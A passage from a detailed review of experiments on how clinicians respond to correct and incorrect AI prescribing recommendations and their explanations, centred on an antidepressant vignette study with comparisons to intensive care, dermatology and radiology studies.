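Bad advice was probably easier to catch in the experiment than it would be in practice, because the clinician read only a few lines and the heart disease was one of a handful of facts. In a clinic, the same fact might be several screens down in the record, or the patient might mention it on the way out. There was also no measured time pressure, and a clinician with a full waiting room presumably has less attention to spare for checking a recommendation than someone answering at home.

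Other differences make the experiment harder or less engaging than practice. Clinicians had less reason to check a dose table or look up an interaction because no patient would suffer from a bad choice. They also couldn't ask the patient questions. Jacobs and colleagues report that all ten primary care clinicians in the team's later interviews emphasised that they choose antidepressants together with the patient. A conversation about weight gain or past side effects could expose a bad recommendation that nothing in the record contradicts. It is unclear whether these differences cancel out, so the size of an effect on vignettes is a poor estimate of its size in a clinic. The experiment is better evidence on whether bad advice can change what experienced prescribers choose.

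The team followed several of Sheringham and colleagues' recommendations. It developed the cases with psychiatrists, checked its example against published guidelines and published the full set of vignettes as a supplement. Many vignette studies do less, and Sheringham and colleagues found good methodological quality in only ten of the 21 studies of variations in health care that they assessed. But the article reports no pilot test and no check that clinicians found the patients realistic or believed that a model had produced the advice. A guideline by Hillen and colleagues, published four years after the article, asks researchers to report all of these. The check on belief matters most here, because clinicians who suspected that the researchers had planted the advice would scrutinize it as they would an exam question.

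### What a better-controlled version would add

The simplest improvement is to verify who is taking part. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* recruited 50 licensed American physicians through Stanford University email lists. Researchers who want a wider sample can send each person a single-use link and check names against state medical boards' public registers. *Strategies for the Identification and Prevention of Survey Fraud* also recommends including an open text question and recording start and stop times, which would have shown how long each clinician spent on a case as well.

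The Stanford trial also had a pre-post design, in which physicians made a decision before they received AI assistance and could then revise it. For antidepressants, the same design would measure overreliance and underreliance directly, whereas Jacobs and colleagues could only compare average scores between scenarios. But deciding first may itself protect against bad advice, since people tend to defend an answer they have committed to. A third group that sees the recommendation straight away, as most software would show it, would show how much difference deciding first makes.

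Giving good and bad advice to separate groups avoids carry-over between scenarios. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) publicly registered the protocol and analysis plan for such a trial, so readers can check the reported analysis against the plan. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians worked on six invented diagnostic cases and were randomly given either error-free ChatGPT suggestions or suggestions with deliberate errors. Separate groups need more participants for the same precision, because differences in skill no longer cancel out. Jacobs and colleagues could instead have kept their within-subject design and written at least 17 patient cases, using each one once and rotating which cases came with good advice, bad advice or none.

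The errors should also come from a source other than the treatments experts ranked lowest. Researchers could run a real model on the invented patients and keep its mistakes, including the minor ones, with the scores it produced. Comparing responses to one model used throughout with responses to a series of unfamiliar models would show how experience with the software changes which recommendations clinicians accept.

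To get closer to practice, the study would need primary care clinicians, actors trained to play the patients and appointments of about 20 minutes. It would be far more expensive than the antidepressant experiment, where $20 gift cards for all 240 people who completed it would have cost $4,800.

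## Measuring the effect of correct and incorrect recommendations

Jacobs and colleagues found that clinicians' mean accuracy score was almost the same across all scenarios with recommendations (0.356) as at baseline (0.357). Clinicians did not ignore the advice completely, though, since their scores fell when it was wrong and rose slightly, perhaps by chance, when it was right.

### Scores with good advice, bad advice and none

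In the table, each 95% confidence interval is the range of true averages that fits the data reasonably well. Each p-value is the probability of a difference from baseline at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. The p-values for correct and incorrect advice are corrected for multiple comparisons.

| | Mean accuracy score | 95% confidence interval | Difference from baseline |
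|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation (baseline) | 0.357 | 0.333 to 0.381 | |
| Correct recommendation | 0.384 | 0.365 to 0.403 | +0.027 (p = 0.366) |
| Incorrect recommendation | 0.299 | 0.275 to 0.322 | −0.058 (p = 0.0018) |
| All scenarios with a recommendation | 0.356 | 0.340 to 0.371 | −0.001 (p = 0.925) |
| Simulated model alone | 0.667 | | +0.310 (p < 0.0001) |

The experiment had two correct recommendations for every incorrect one, so the overall average with advice is (2 × 0.384 + 0.299) / 3 = 0.356. A small gain in two thirds of the scenarios cancelled out a larger loss in the other third.

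Incorrect advice reduces prescribing accuracy by a small amount, 0.16 standard deviations. This is equivalent to about 12 in every 100 prescriptions dropping one grade on the accuracy scale, from fair to poor. That seems enough to matter if many prescribers use the same software.

The experiment found no significant gain from correct advice, but this is weak evidence that correct advice does not help. The published test statistics imply a plausible range of −0.007 to 0.061 for the true gain, which would have had to be about 0.05 for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even a gain of 0.061 would be small, though, compared with the 0.643 a clinician would have gained by accepting every correct recommendation.

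The most reliable result is the difference of 0.085 between correct and incorrect advice (p < 0.0001), because it does not depend on the baseline. The baseline is less reliable because of carry-over between scenarios. If clinicians' memory of earlier lists raised it by 0.015, the true gain from correct advice and the true loss from incorrect advice would each be a little over 0.04.

The same pattern appears under a different marking scheme. On the four-point scale of the 2019 workshop report, Jacobs and colleagues found average scores of 1.691 without advice, 1.754 with correct advice and 1.573 with incorrect advice. Again, only the drop with incorrect advice was statistically significant. Because both reports use data from the same clinicians, this result checks the scoring but is not a replication.

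The small number of patients is a bigger concern. If the whole drop in scores came from one of the five patient vignettes, scores on that vignette would have fallen by about 0.29, and the experiment would show only that many clinicians overlook one particular contraindication.

### How often a model would have to be right

A model that is right more often than the simulated one would presumably help more. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the top recommendation is correct. If good and bad advice affect clinicians as they did in the experiment, the average score will be

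0.384*p* + 0.299(1 − *p*)

This equals the baseline of 0.357 when *p* = 0.058 / (0.027 + 0.058), so the top recommendation must be right about 68% of the time for clinicians to match their baseline. The simulated model was right 67% of the time, which is why the effects of its correct and incorrect recommendations cancelled out.

| Share of top recommendations that are correct | Model alone | Clinicians with the model's advice |
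|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.68 | 0.357 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.376 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.380 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.384 |

Clinicians would therefore gain very little from a much more accurate model unless they also responded to it differently. Raising the model's accuracy from 68% to 95% would improve their average by 0.023, about the same as moving five in every 100 prescriptions up by one grade.

Prescribers would probably respond differently, but the calculation assumes that the two effects stay constant. Long use of a reliable model might lead prescribers to accept more of its good advice but also to check it less, so each rare error would do more damage than the 0.058 in the experiment.

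The calculation also assumes that the gain of 0.027 is real, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true gain is zero, no model can be accurate enough to help, and one that is right 95% of the time would leave clinicians at 0.354. Given the uncertainty in all three averages, the break-even point could be anywhere from about one third to 100%. The best estimate varies less. It is 65% on the 2019 scale, and the correction of 0.015 for remembered lists would lower it to about 50%.

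A study of skin images gives a similar figure. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper et al., 2025), 223 dermatologists classified 24 cases, first unaided and then with a model's advice. Their accuracy rose by 3 percentage points when the advice was correct and fell by 7 when it was incorrect. By the same calculation, the advice would have to be correct about 70% of the time for the gains to offset the losses. Accuracy rose by one point on average, so the model was presumably correct more often than that.

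The 68% break-even rate is not directly comparable with the language models' scores on written cases, because a real model whose mistakes are milder than those in the experiment could break even at a lower rate. For bipolar depression, GPT-4 Turbo put the experts' top choice first in about half of its answers, but most of its other first choices were not the experts' worst drugs.

### Good advice that clinicians did not take up

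A clinician who accepted every correct recommendation and prescribed as usual whenever the recommendation was wrong would average (2 × 1 + 0.357) / 3 = 0.786, better than either the model or the clinician alone. The actual average was 0.356, which is 0.430 lower.

Underreliance, or clinicians' failure to take up good recommendations, accounts for 0.411 of this shortfall, about 95%. Clinicians scored 0.384 instead of 1 in the two thirds of scenarios with correct advice. Overreliance accounts for the remaining 0.019, from a loss of 0.058 in the other third of scenarios.

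Accepting bad advice is more serious than ignoring good advice, though. A clinician who ignores a good recommendation leaves the patient with the drug they would have received anyway, whereas one who switches to venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease because the software recommended it exposes the patient to a new risk. Someone deciding whether to approve the software could reasonably give the 0.019 much more weight than its size suggests.

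Clinicians seem to have given the top recommendation little weight. Replacing the panel's best drug with its worst changed the recommended drug's score from 1 to 0, but changed the clinicians' average score by only 0.085. That is the change we would see if clinicians adopted the top drug in about 8.5% of cases and otherwise prescribed as usual.

If clinicians had followed correct and incorrect recommendations equally often in this way, their unaided average would have been 0.327, just below the published interval for the baseline. To match the observed baseline exactly, they would have had to switch to a correct recommendation in about 4% of cases and to an incorrect one in about 16%. Incorrect recommendations may have been more persuasive, for instance if they named drugs that clinicians already liked. But the evidence for this difference is borderline, and clinicians' memory of earlier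 lists could also have produced it.

The clinicians did not make full use of the rest of the list either. When the top recommendation was correct, the panel considered all five listed drugs reasonable. If "reasonable" means a score of at least 0.5, choosing only from the list would have given an average of at least 0.5. The actual average was 0.384, so at least 23% of the choices would have come from outside the list.

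This underreliance may have been reasonable. Jacobs and colleagues describe the simulated model as nearly twice as accurate as clinicians working alone, but the clinicians could not have known this, because every recommendation seemed to come from an unfamiliar model. The model's advantage also depended on the researchers' decision to make one recommendation in three wrong. If they had made one in four wrong, it would have scored 0.75. Some clinicians may also have rejected "correct" advice because they disagreed with the panel, in which case the calculation counts a difference of opinion as underreliance.

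### Measuring reliance on individual decisions

Average scores show the net result of following and rejecting advice, but they do not show how often clinicians did either. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's reliance level as

Pr(final choice = model's choice, given that the model's choice differs from the person's own)

Agreement with a model's recommendation is not enough to show that a clinician relied on it. A psychiatrist who was already going to prescribe mirtazapine would agree with a model that recommends it, but would not have relied on the model. To measure reliance, a researcher has to know what the clinician would have chosen for the same case without advice.

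Guo and colleagues then split the loss from imperfect use of advice into reliance loss, which comes from following the model too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. For example, a clinician might accept eight of the 12 recommendations, which is the right number, but include all four incorrect ones. That clinician has no reliance loss but does much worse than one who accepts the eight correct ones.

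Reluctance to use a model and failure to notice its errors need different remedies. Telling clinicians how accurate a model is might correct a general reluctance to use it, but it would not help them spot the patient for whom the model is wrong. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with a model's help. They found that participants followed the model somewhat too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from failing to tell which of the model's answers to accept.

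Jacobs and colleagues' averages suggest that the antidepressant clinicians had a large reliance loss. Guo and colleagues set the minimum for useful collaboration at the score of the better party alone, which is 0.667 here. The maximum is 0.786. The clinicians scored far below the minimum, which even a clinician who could not tell good advice from bad would have reached by accepting every recommendation.

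The experiment's raw data would allow a more direct calculation, because each clinician also chose a drug for each of the five patients without advice. A researcher could compare each clinician's choices for the same patient with and without advice. Despite the carry-over between scenarios, this would show how many clinicians switched to the wrong drug, which the published averages do not show.

### What clinicians reported about the advice

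Clinicians in the antidepressant experiment rated correct recommendations only slightly more useful than incorrect ones. The average ratings were 3.52 and 3.40 out of 5, a statistically significant difference of 0.11 standard deviations. Incorrect recommendations made prescribing worse, yet clinicians still rated them above the middle of the scale. Many hospitals evaluate new software by asking staff whether they find it helpful, which would have given a misleading answer in this experiment.

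Clinicians' confidence in their own choices also barely changed. They rated it 3.67 without advice, 3.65 with correct advice and 3.62 with incorrect advice, and these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.133). Jacobs and colleagues take this to mean that clinicians had trouble judging their own performance. That may be right, but the loss of accuracy was small, so even clinicians who judged themselves perfectly might have lowered their ratings only a little. It is safer to conclude that asking clinicians how confident they were would not have revealed the loss of accuracy.

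Other studies have found similar gaps between how clinicians rate advice and what they decide. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect advice but still accepted half of it. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to be more confident when the software was on, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058).

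Self-reports can't replace a count of good and bad prescriptions, because clinicians can only report the errors they notice. They are still useful for other purposes, such as finding out whether prescribers are annoyed by a tool. Those who are will probably stop using it, and an accuracy score would not predict that.

### Familiarity with machine learning

In the experiment, clinicians who described themselves as not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that experience with machine-learning models may make clinicians less willing to use the models' advice.

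The other correlations make this explanation less convincing. Clinicians who reported more familiarity were less accurate (r = −0.188), more confident (r = 0.129) and more likely to call the recommendations useful (r = 0.317). They were therefore less likely to follow the advice even though they rated it more highly, whereas well-informed sceptics would presumably have given it low ratings.

A less interesting explanation is that some respondents did not take the task seriously. Someone picking at random from the 24 drugs would match the recommended one about 4% of the time, close to the 5% match rate among the 45 people who said they were extremely familiar. A competent prescriber who ignored the advice would probably match it more often, because two thirds of the recommended drugs were the panel's best choices. Someone who clicked near the top of every rating scale and chose drugs arbitrarily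 would report high familiarity, confidence and usefulness, and would prescribe badly.

This is only a guess, though it fits the possibility that some respondents were not clinicians. If all 45 chose at random, the remaining clinicians' response to the advice would be about a quarter larger than the published averages, for both good and bad advice. Anyone with the raw data could test this by leaving those respondents out.

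The correlations are also less certain than their p-values imply. The team measured familiarity once per person, and a correlation of 0.129 among 220 people would have a p-value of about 0.06. The published p-value is below 0.0001, so the calculation must have treated each person's answers as independent observations. These were secondary analyses, and the experiment did not assign people to levels of familiarity.

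Self-rated familiarity is also a poor measure of knowledge. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to rate their own expertise in machine learning and then tested them. Low scorers' self-ratings were spread almost evenly across all five levels, and more low scorers than medium or high scorers called themselves experts.

Participants in that study also followed advice far more readily than the clinicians choosing antidepressants. The participants had to tell similar animals apart or judge which of two crowds was larger, and wrong recommendations lowered their accuracy by about 36 percentage points on both tasks. Every group followed some wrong advice, though the 19 people who did best on the tests of mathematics and machine learning resisted it better than most. Psychiatrists can rely on training and habit when choosing a drug, which may be why both good and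 bad advice affected them so little.

### Comparison with other human-AI experiments

The clinicians choosing antidepressants did worse than the model alone, which is common. In the most cited summary, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

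On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). When the AI alone did better than the person alone, the combination fell even further behind the AI (*g* = −0.54). When the person alone did better, the combination usually did better than both (*g* = 0.46).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a study by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface on two tasks, with a model that was right 73% of the time on each. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the model's help, still below the model. On bird photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the model.

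In the antidepressant experiment, as in the hotel review experiment, the model did much better than the people. With the model's advice, the reviewers closed more than three quarters of the gap, but the clinicians did not improve on their unaided scores at all. They fell short of the model by 0.75 standard deviations, a larger deficit than is typical. This result is unusual because most of the experiments found that advice helped people at least somewhat.

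Vaccaro and colleagues' dataset includes the antidepressant experiment, so their meta-analysis is not independent support for that experiment's result. The gain of 0.64 may also be too high, because they found signs that researchers are more likely to publish experiments in which people improve with AI.

Newer evidence covers generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in their earlier dataset. They excluded experiments with simulated models, like the antidepressant experiment. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35).

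The agreement between the two analyses is reassuring, but the newer one has weaknesses. AI agents searched for the papers, chose which to include and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 54 experiments also measured the AI alone, and removing eight outliers reduced the shortfall to −0.20. Effects varied greatly between experiments, so neither average predicts the effect of a particular tool in a particular clinic. For clinicians working with language models, *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 meta-analysis that found possible benefits on some tasks and considerable uncertainty.

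These experiments may also underestimate what people could achieve with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. With this feedback, people working with AI tended to outperform both people alone and AI alone (*g* = 0.12). Without it, they tended to do worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.17).

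Neither figure differs clearly from zero. None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, so the experiments that gave feedback may also have differed in other ways. Still, the explanation is plausible, because people are unlikely to learn when to trust a model if they never find out when it was wrong.

The clinicians in the antidepressant study had little chance to learn about any model, since none appeared twice. Prescribers in practice would use one model but get very poor feedback, because most patients are still ill after 12 weeks even on a sensible first choice of drug. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder. A prescriber could use the software for years without finding out which of its recommendations were bad, so training would probably need practice cases whose answers experts had already agreed on.

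## Testing whether explanations help clinicians reject bad recommendations

Prescribers who seldom learn how a recommendation turned out could still catch a bad one immediately if they could see the reasons behind it. This is the main safety argument for explainable AI, a group of methods for showing what led a model to its output. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) breaks the argument into steps. A clinician receives an unsafe recommendation with an explanation, notices a flaw in the explanation or finds nothing in it to justify such an odd choice, and so rejects the advice.

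For the patient with hypertensive heart disease, a psychiatrist might look at the items behind the venlafaxine recommendation, see that heart disease is not among them, and prescribe something else. But the psychiatrist may not read the explanation, or the explanation may look just as good when the advice is wrong. Some people may also assume the advice is sound simply because it comes with reasons.

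### Four versions of the same advice

In the antidepressant experiment, Jacobs and colleagues showed the recommendations alone, with a list of features from the patient's history, with prescribing heuristics, or with the placebo sentence about diagnosis codes. The heuristics included rules against some drugs and rules in favour of others.

The placebo works like a sugar pill in a drug trial. An explanation can influence a clinician through its content or just by being present, because advice that comes with reasons looks more carefully considered. Comparing a feature-based explanation with no explanation measures both effects together. Comparing the placebo with no explanation measures the effect of presence alone, and comparing the feature-based explanation with the placebo measures the effect of content.

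### Scores for each explanation

The table shows average accuracy scores. The last column is the gap between the scores with correct and incorrect advice, which indicates how much the recommendations influenced clinicians. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice.

| Explanation | Correct advice | Incorrect advice (95% confidence interval) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 (0.250 to 0.345) | 0.096 |
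| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 (0.262 to 0.359) | 0.046 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 (0.214 to 0.310) | 0.135 |
| Heuristic-based | 0.390 | 0.327 (0.277 to 0.376) | 0.063 |

With incorrect advice, all four averages were below the baseline, but only the feature-based condition was significantly below it after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.004, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations). This doesn't establish that feature-based explanations made bad advice more harmful, which would require comparing that condition with incorrect advice given without an explanation. Jacobs and colleagues come close to making that claim when they write that explanations "can exacerbate issues of overreliance".

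The data do not show that the explanation itself did any damage, because the baseline is no advice at all. The relevant comparison is between 0.262, the score for bad advice with an explanation, and 0.298, the score for equally bad advice without one. The difference is 0.036, but based on the published intervals, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 0.10 to a gain of 0.03. The team found no significant difference between any two types of explanation.

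The heuristic-based explanation's score of 0.327 was not significantly below the baseline, but it was not significantly above 0.298 either, so there is no good evidence that the rules protected clinicians from bad recommendations. Even the largest difference in the column, between the heuristic-based and feature-based scores, has a p-value of about 0.06 before any correction.

The experiment was too small to settle whether explanations help clinicians reject bad recommendations. Each clinician saw only one incorrect recommendation with each type of explanation, which left about 180 usable answers per type. If one type had brought the score with bad advice from 0.298 all the way back to the baseline, the experiment would have had roughly a 40% chance of detecting the improvement, or about one chance in seven after correcting for all ten possible comparisons. The usual 80% chance would have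 required about 490 answers per type, even without the correction.

Explanations did not help clinicians follow good advice either. Scores with correct advice ranged from 0.357 to 0.397, with no significant effect of explanation type (p = 0.239). Clinicians lost far more by ignoring good recommendations than by following bad ones, so an explanation that only made them more willing to follow the model could have raised the average score a lot, but none of the three did.

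Feature-based explanations may have made clinicians follow the recommendation more often whether it was right or wrong, judging by the gaps in the last column. The gap was three times as large as with the placebo, and that difference is borderline significant on its own (p of about 0.05). But the comparison deserves little weight because it was chosen after seeing the results and compares the largest of four gaps with the smallest. With two correct recommendations for every incorrect one, the four conditions average between 0.342 and 0.369, all close to the baseline.

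Clinicians' usefulness ratings did not reveal a problem. They rated incorrect advice with a feature-based explanation 3.48 out of 5, compared with 3.36 to 3.38 for the other three conditions, and the difference was not significant.

### Why a short list of features might mislead

Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the feature-based explanations were persuasive because they contained limited information that was easy to read. They cite earlier research in which people judged explanations with fewer causes to be more probable. However, they acknowledge that their own explanations did not differ in the number of causes, so that research supports their account only loosely. They conclude that showing less information is not always better.

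Chance is the simplest alternative, given how wide the intervals are. Another possibility is that the two kinds of explanation differ in what they let a clinician check. The list of four highlighted items makes the error hard to see whether or not it includes the patient's heart disease. If it does, the clinician may assume that the model took the heart disease into account and still recommended venlafaxine. If it doesn't, the clinician has to notice the omission while the display directs attention to the listed items.

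Unlike a feature list, a rule against venlafaxine in patients with high blood pressure does not come from the model, so it can contradict the recommendation on the same screen. On this account, the length of an explanation matters less than whether it contains anything independent of the advice. The heuristic-based explanation had the best score with bad advice, but the experiment can't separate the effects of length and independence because the rules were both longer and more independent than the feature lists. Testing a longer list of features and a shorter list of rules would separate them.

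The results don't support the idea that any explanation is enough to win clinicians over. If it were, the gap should have been larger with the placebo explanation than with no explanation, but it was smaller (0.046 against 0.096). This difference, too, could easily be due to chance.

### Explained doses in intensive care

A second test of explained prescribing advice used a real model and measured influence on a continuous scale. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Too much or too little of either can be fatal, and there is no agreed best dose.

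Each doctor treated 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice. The patients came from the records of Boston intensive care units. For some, the doctors saw only the patient's data. For others, they also saw either the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients or a dose recommended by a model called the AI Clinician, with or without an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the team could measure how much each kind of information changed the dose.

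| Information shown | Average shift in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI recommendation | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation made no noticeable difference. The type of explanation also had no clear effect in the antidepressant experiment. Doctors spent about the same time on cases with an explanation (about 83 seconds) as on cases without one (79 seconds).

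However, the study measured how far the advice shifted doctors' doses, not whether those doses were right, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients. An explanation could lead doctors to follow good advice more closely and bad advice less closely, yet leave the average shift unchanged. The result is evidence against the idea that explanations make doctors more compliant, but weaker evidence on whether they help doctors catch errors.

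Nagendran and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the lack of effect. The recommendation alone may have persuaded every doctor who was willing to change their mind. The explanations may have been too basic, or doctors facing a series of tiring decisions may have chosen early on whether to read them. Some doctors said the features in the explanation did not seem physiologically plausible.

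The doctors' reaction is understandable given how the explanations worked. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a dose for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. These measurements helped explain why the patient was in that group, but not why the system recommended, for example, less fluid.

Better explanations might not solve the problem. As Nagendran and colleagues note, one attraction of AI is that it can find patterns in large datasets that doctors don't see, and doctors are unlikely to be convinced by explanations based on those patterns. A doctor who rejects every recommendation whose explanation seems implausible would therefore lose some of the most valuable advice along with the errors.

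### Where doctors look when the advice is unsafe

The 2024 eye-tracking study by the same team tested whether doctors look at an explanation when the advice seems wrong. Nineteen intensive care physicians wore glasses that recorded their gaze while they treated six simulated patients with sepsis. A mannequin with a working monitor represented each patient, and an experimenter played the nurse. The physicians chose their doses, saw a recommendation that the researchers had made up, and could then revise their choices. In two of the six cases, the recommended doses were dangerously high or low.

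The screen showed four explanations, one in each corner. The first described in words how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, and the second gave the predicted change in the risk of death. The third ranked the five most important features, and the fourth showed the three past cases that had most influenced the model.

The physicians noticed the unsafe advice. They fixated on the AI screen 962 times on average in the unsafe cases and 704 times in the safe ones (p = 0.002). Their final vasopressor doses were also much further from the unsafe recommendations than from the safe ones (0.30 against 0.04 micrograms per kg per minute), although the distances were similar for fluid. But the extra attention went mostly to the recommendation rather than to its explanation. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that explanations did not seem to protect physicians from bad advice.

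This conclusion is tentative for three reasons. First, physicians looked at the explanations about a quarter more often in the unsafe cases (94 times against 75), and the team's calculation suggests that the sample was too small to tell whether that difference was real. Second, the explanations were identical in the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so studying them closely could not have helped a physician tell good advice from bad. Third, the team made the unsafe doses deliberately extreme. Intensive care doctors can recognise such doses without an explanation, and explanations should matter most for moderate errors.

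The physicians did take the system into account. In a companion simulation, described in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. In the eye-tracking study, physicians rated the explanations 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of each explanation did not correlate with how much they had looked at it.

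### Persuasion without information

Explanations had a much larger effect on medical students than on practising doctors. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave 257 students in Wuhan 15 questions each from a bank used in Chinese medical examinations. The paper describes the task as diagnosis, but the students had to choose the right drug out of five, so it is closer to the antidepressant experiment than to most studies of diagnosis.

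Students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, saw GPT-4o's advice, and then revised their answer. GPT-4o was right on 73% of the questions in the bank, and the students had scored 62% on a preliminary test. Half of the students also saw an explanation of the advice, a paragraph of medical reasoning. The explanation raised the average probability that students gave to the correct drug from 87.4% to 93.7% when the advice was right, and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the advice was wrong.

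On balance the explanations helped, because the model was right 73% of the time. The net gain was 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, or about 3.3 percentage points. If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would produce a net gain for any model that is right more than about 44% of the time. But the explanations did not make the students better at telling good advice from bad.

This is clearest in the cases where the student and the model disagreed and one of them was right. As defined earlier, *r* is the share of good advice that a person accepts in such cases, and *w* is the share of bad advice they accept. The students' final probabilities give rough values for both.

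| | Good advice accepted (*r*) | Bad advice accepted (*w*) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 75% | 64% | 10 points |
| With explanation | 88% | 79% | 10 points |

Explanations raised *r* and *w* by about 14 points each, so the difference between them did not change. The effect was like that of a general instruction to trust the model more. This helps students who would otherwise ignore a good model, but it harms those who had the right answer and gave it up.

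Khanna and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of belief. Suppose that a student gives drug B a 30% chance of being right, and that a model which is right 73% of the time then recommends B. If the model's errors fall evenly on the other four drugs, the student should now believe in B with a probability of

0.30 × 0.73 / (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.27/4) ≈ 0.82

A good explanation makes the student more confident than this. In the model, the explanation multiplies the term 0.30 × 0.73 by a weight of e^(λ*q*), where *q* is how good the explanation seems and λ is how easily explanations sway the student. With a weight of 2, the student's belief in B rises to 0.90.

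The extra confidence would be justified if convincing explanations came more often with correct recommendations. Khanna and colleagues assume that they do not, because a language model generates its reasoning from the case and its chosen answer, without access to the true answer. On this assumption, the text is equally fluent whether the recommendation is right or wrong. People, by contrast, often hesitate or hedge when their argument is weak.

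The students overrated GPT-4o, which was 73% accurate, even without explanations. They changed their beliefs as if it were 84% accurate when it was right and 76% accurate when it was wrong. Explanations raised these figures to 88% and 79%.

Explanations still made students less accurate on wrong advice when the advice included the model's uncertainty. Some students saw advice such as "70% B, 30% A" instead of a single drug. When the advice was wrong, adding an explanation lowered their accuracy by 6.6 percentage points (from 18.2% to 11.6%), compared with 3.1 points (from 10.4% to 7.3%) for students who saw a single drug. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities amplify the harm, but the standard errors are too large to establish this. Dropping the probabilities on this evidence would be a mistake, because students who saw them were still more accurate on wrong advice than those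 who saw a single drug, with or without an explanation.

A misleading explanation can be hard to fault. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles with the help of an image classifier. The classifier labelled one abnormal but benign mole as melanoma, and the explanation, written by the language model GPT-4V, described the mole as asymmetrical. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign for melanoma, but abnormal moles can also look somewhat asymmetrical. Xu and colleagues found few invented signs in the explanations, but many mentions of criteria that were only partly present.

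Written explanations made correct advice more helpful to these participants and wrong advice more harmful. With a written explanation, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the advice was correct and fell by 21.1 when it was wrong. When they saw only the prediction and the model's confidence, it rose by 8.6 and fell by 14.6. People also trusted the written explanations more than other kinds when dermatologists had rated their quality as low.

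### Explanations that differ when the advice is wrong

Khanna and colleagues' assumption that explanations are equally good for right and wrong answers does not always hold. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), three radiologists rated how much correct information a chest X-ray model's explanations contained. Explanations of wrong advice generally scored much lower, so a reader able to judge them would have had a clue that the advice might be wrong.

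The readers were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 images with advice that was right 70% of the time. For a quarter of the images they saw the advice alone, and for the rest they also saw a written explanation, a saliency map (a coloured overlay marking the areas that most influenced the model), or both. Averaged over all the images, the format made no significant difference.

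When the advice was wrong, readers were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a map alone. Text seems to have encouraged agreement whatever its quality. When the advice was wrong but the text contained a lot of correct information, readers were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the advice than when they saw no explanation.

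Text and map together worked best when right advice came with a good explanation or wrong advice came with a poor one. Readers were then 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation. When the quality of the explanation did not match the advice, readers tended to do worse with maps than with no explanation. This partly supports the original hope, since clinicians can use a bad explanation to spot bad advice. But the explanation has to get worse when the model is wrong, and its format has to let clinicians see that. Kayser and colleagues chose their images so that good and poor explanations were about equally common, so the balance of benefit and harm might be different in a hospital.

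Readers ranked text alone first on average and maps last, but text alone was not the format that helped them most. They thought the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although both used the same classifier. They spent 36 seconds on an image with advice alone and 43 seconds with text and a map.

### Who benefits

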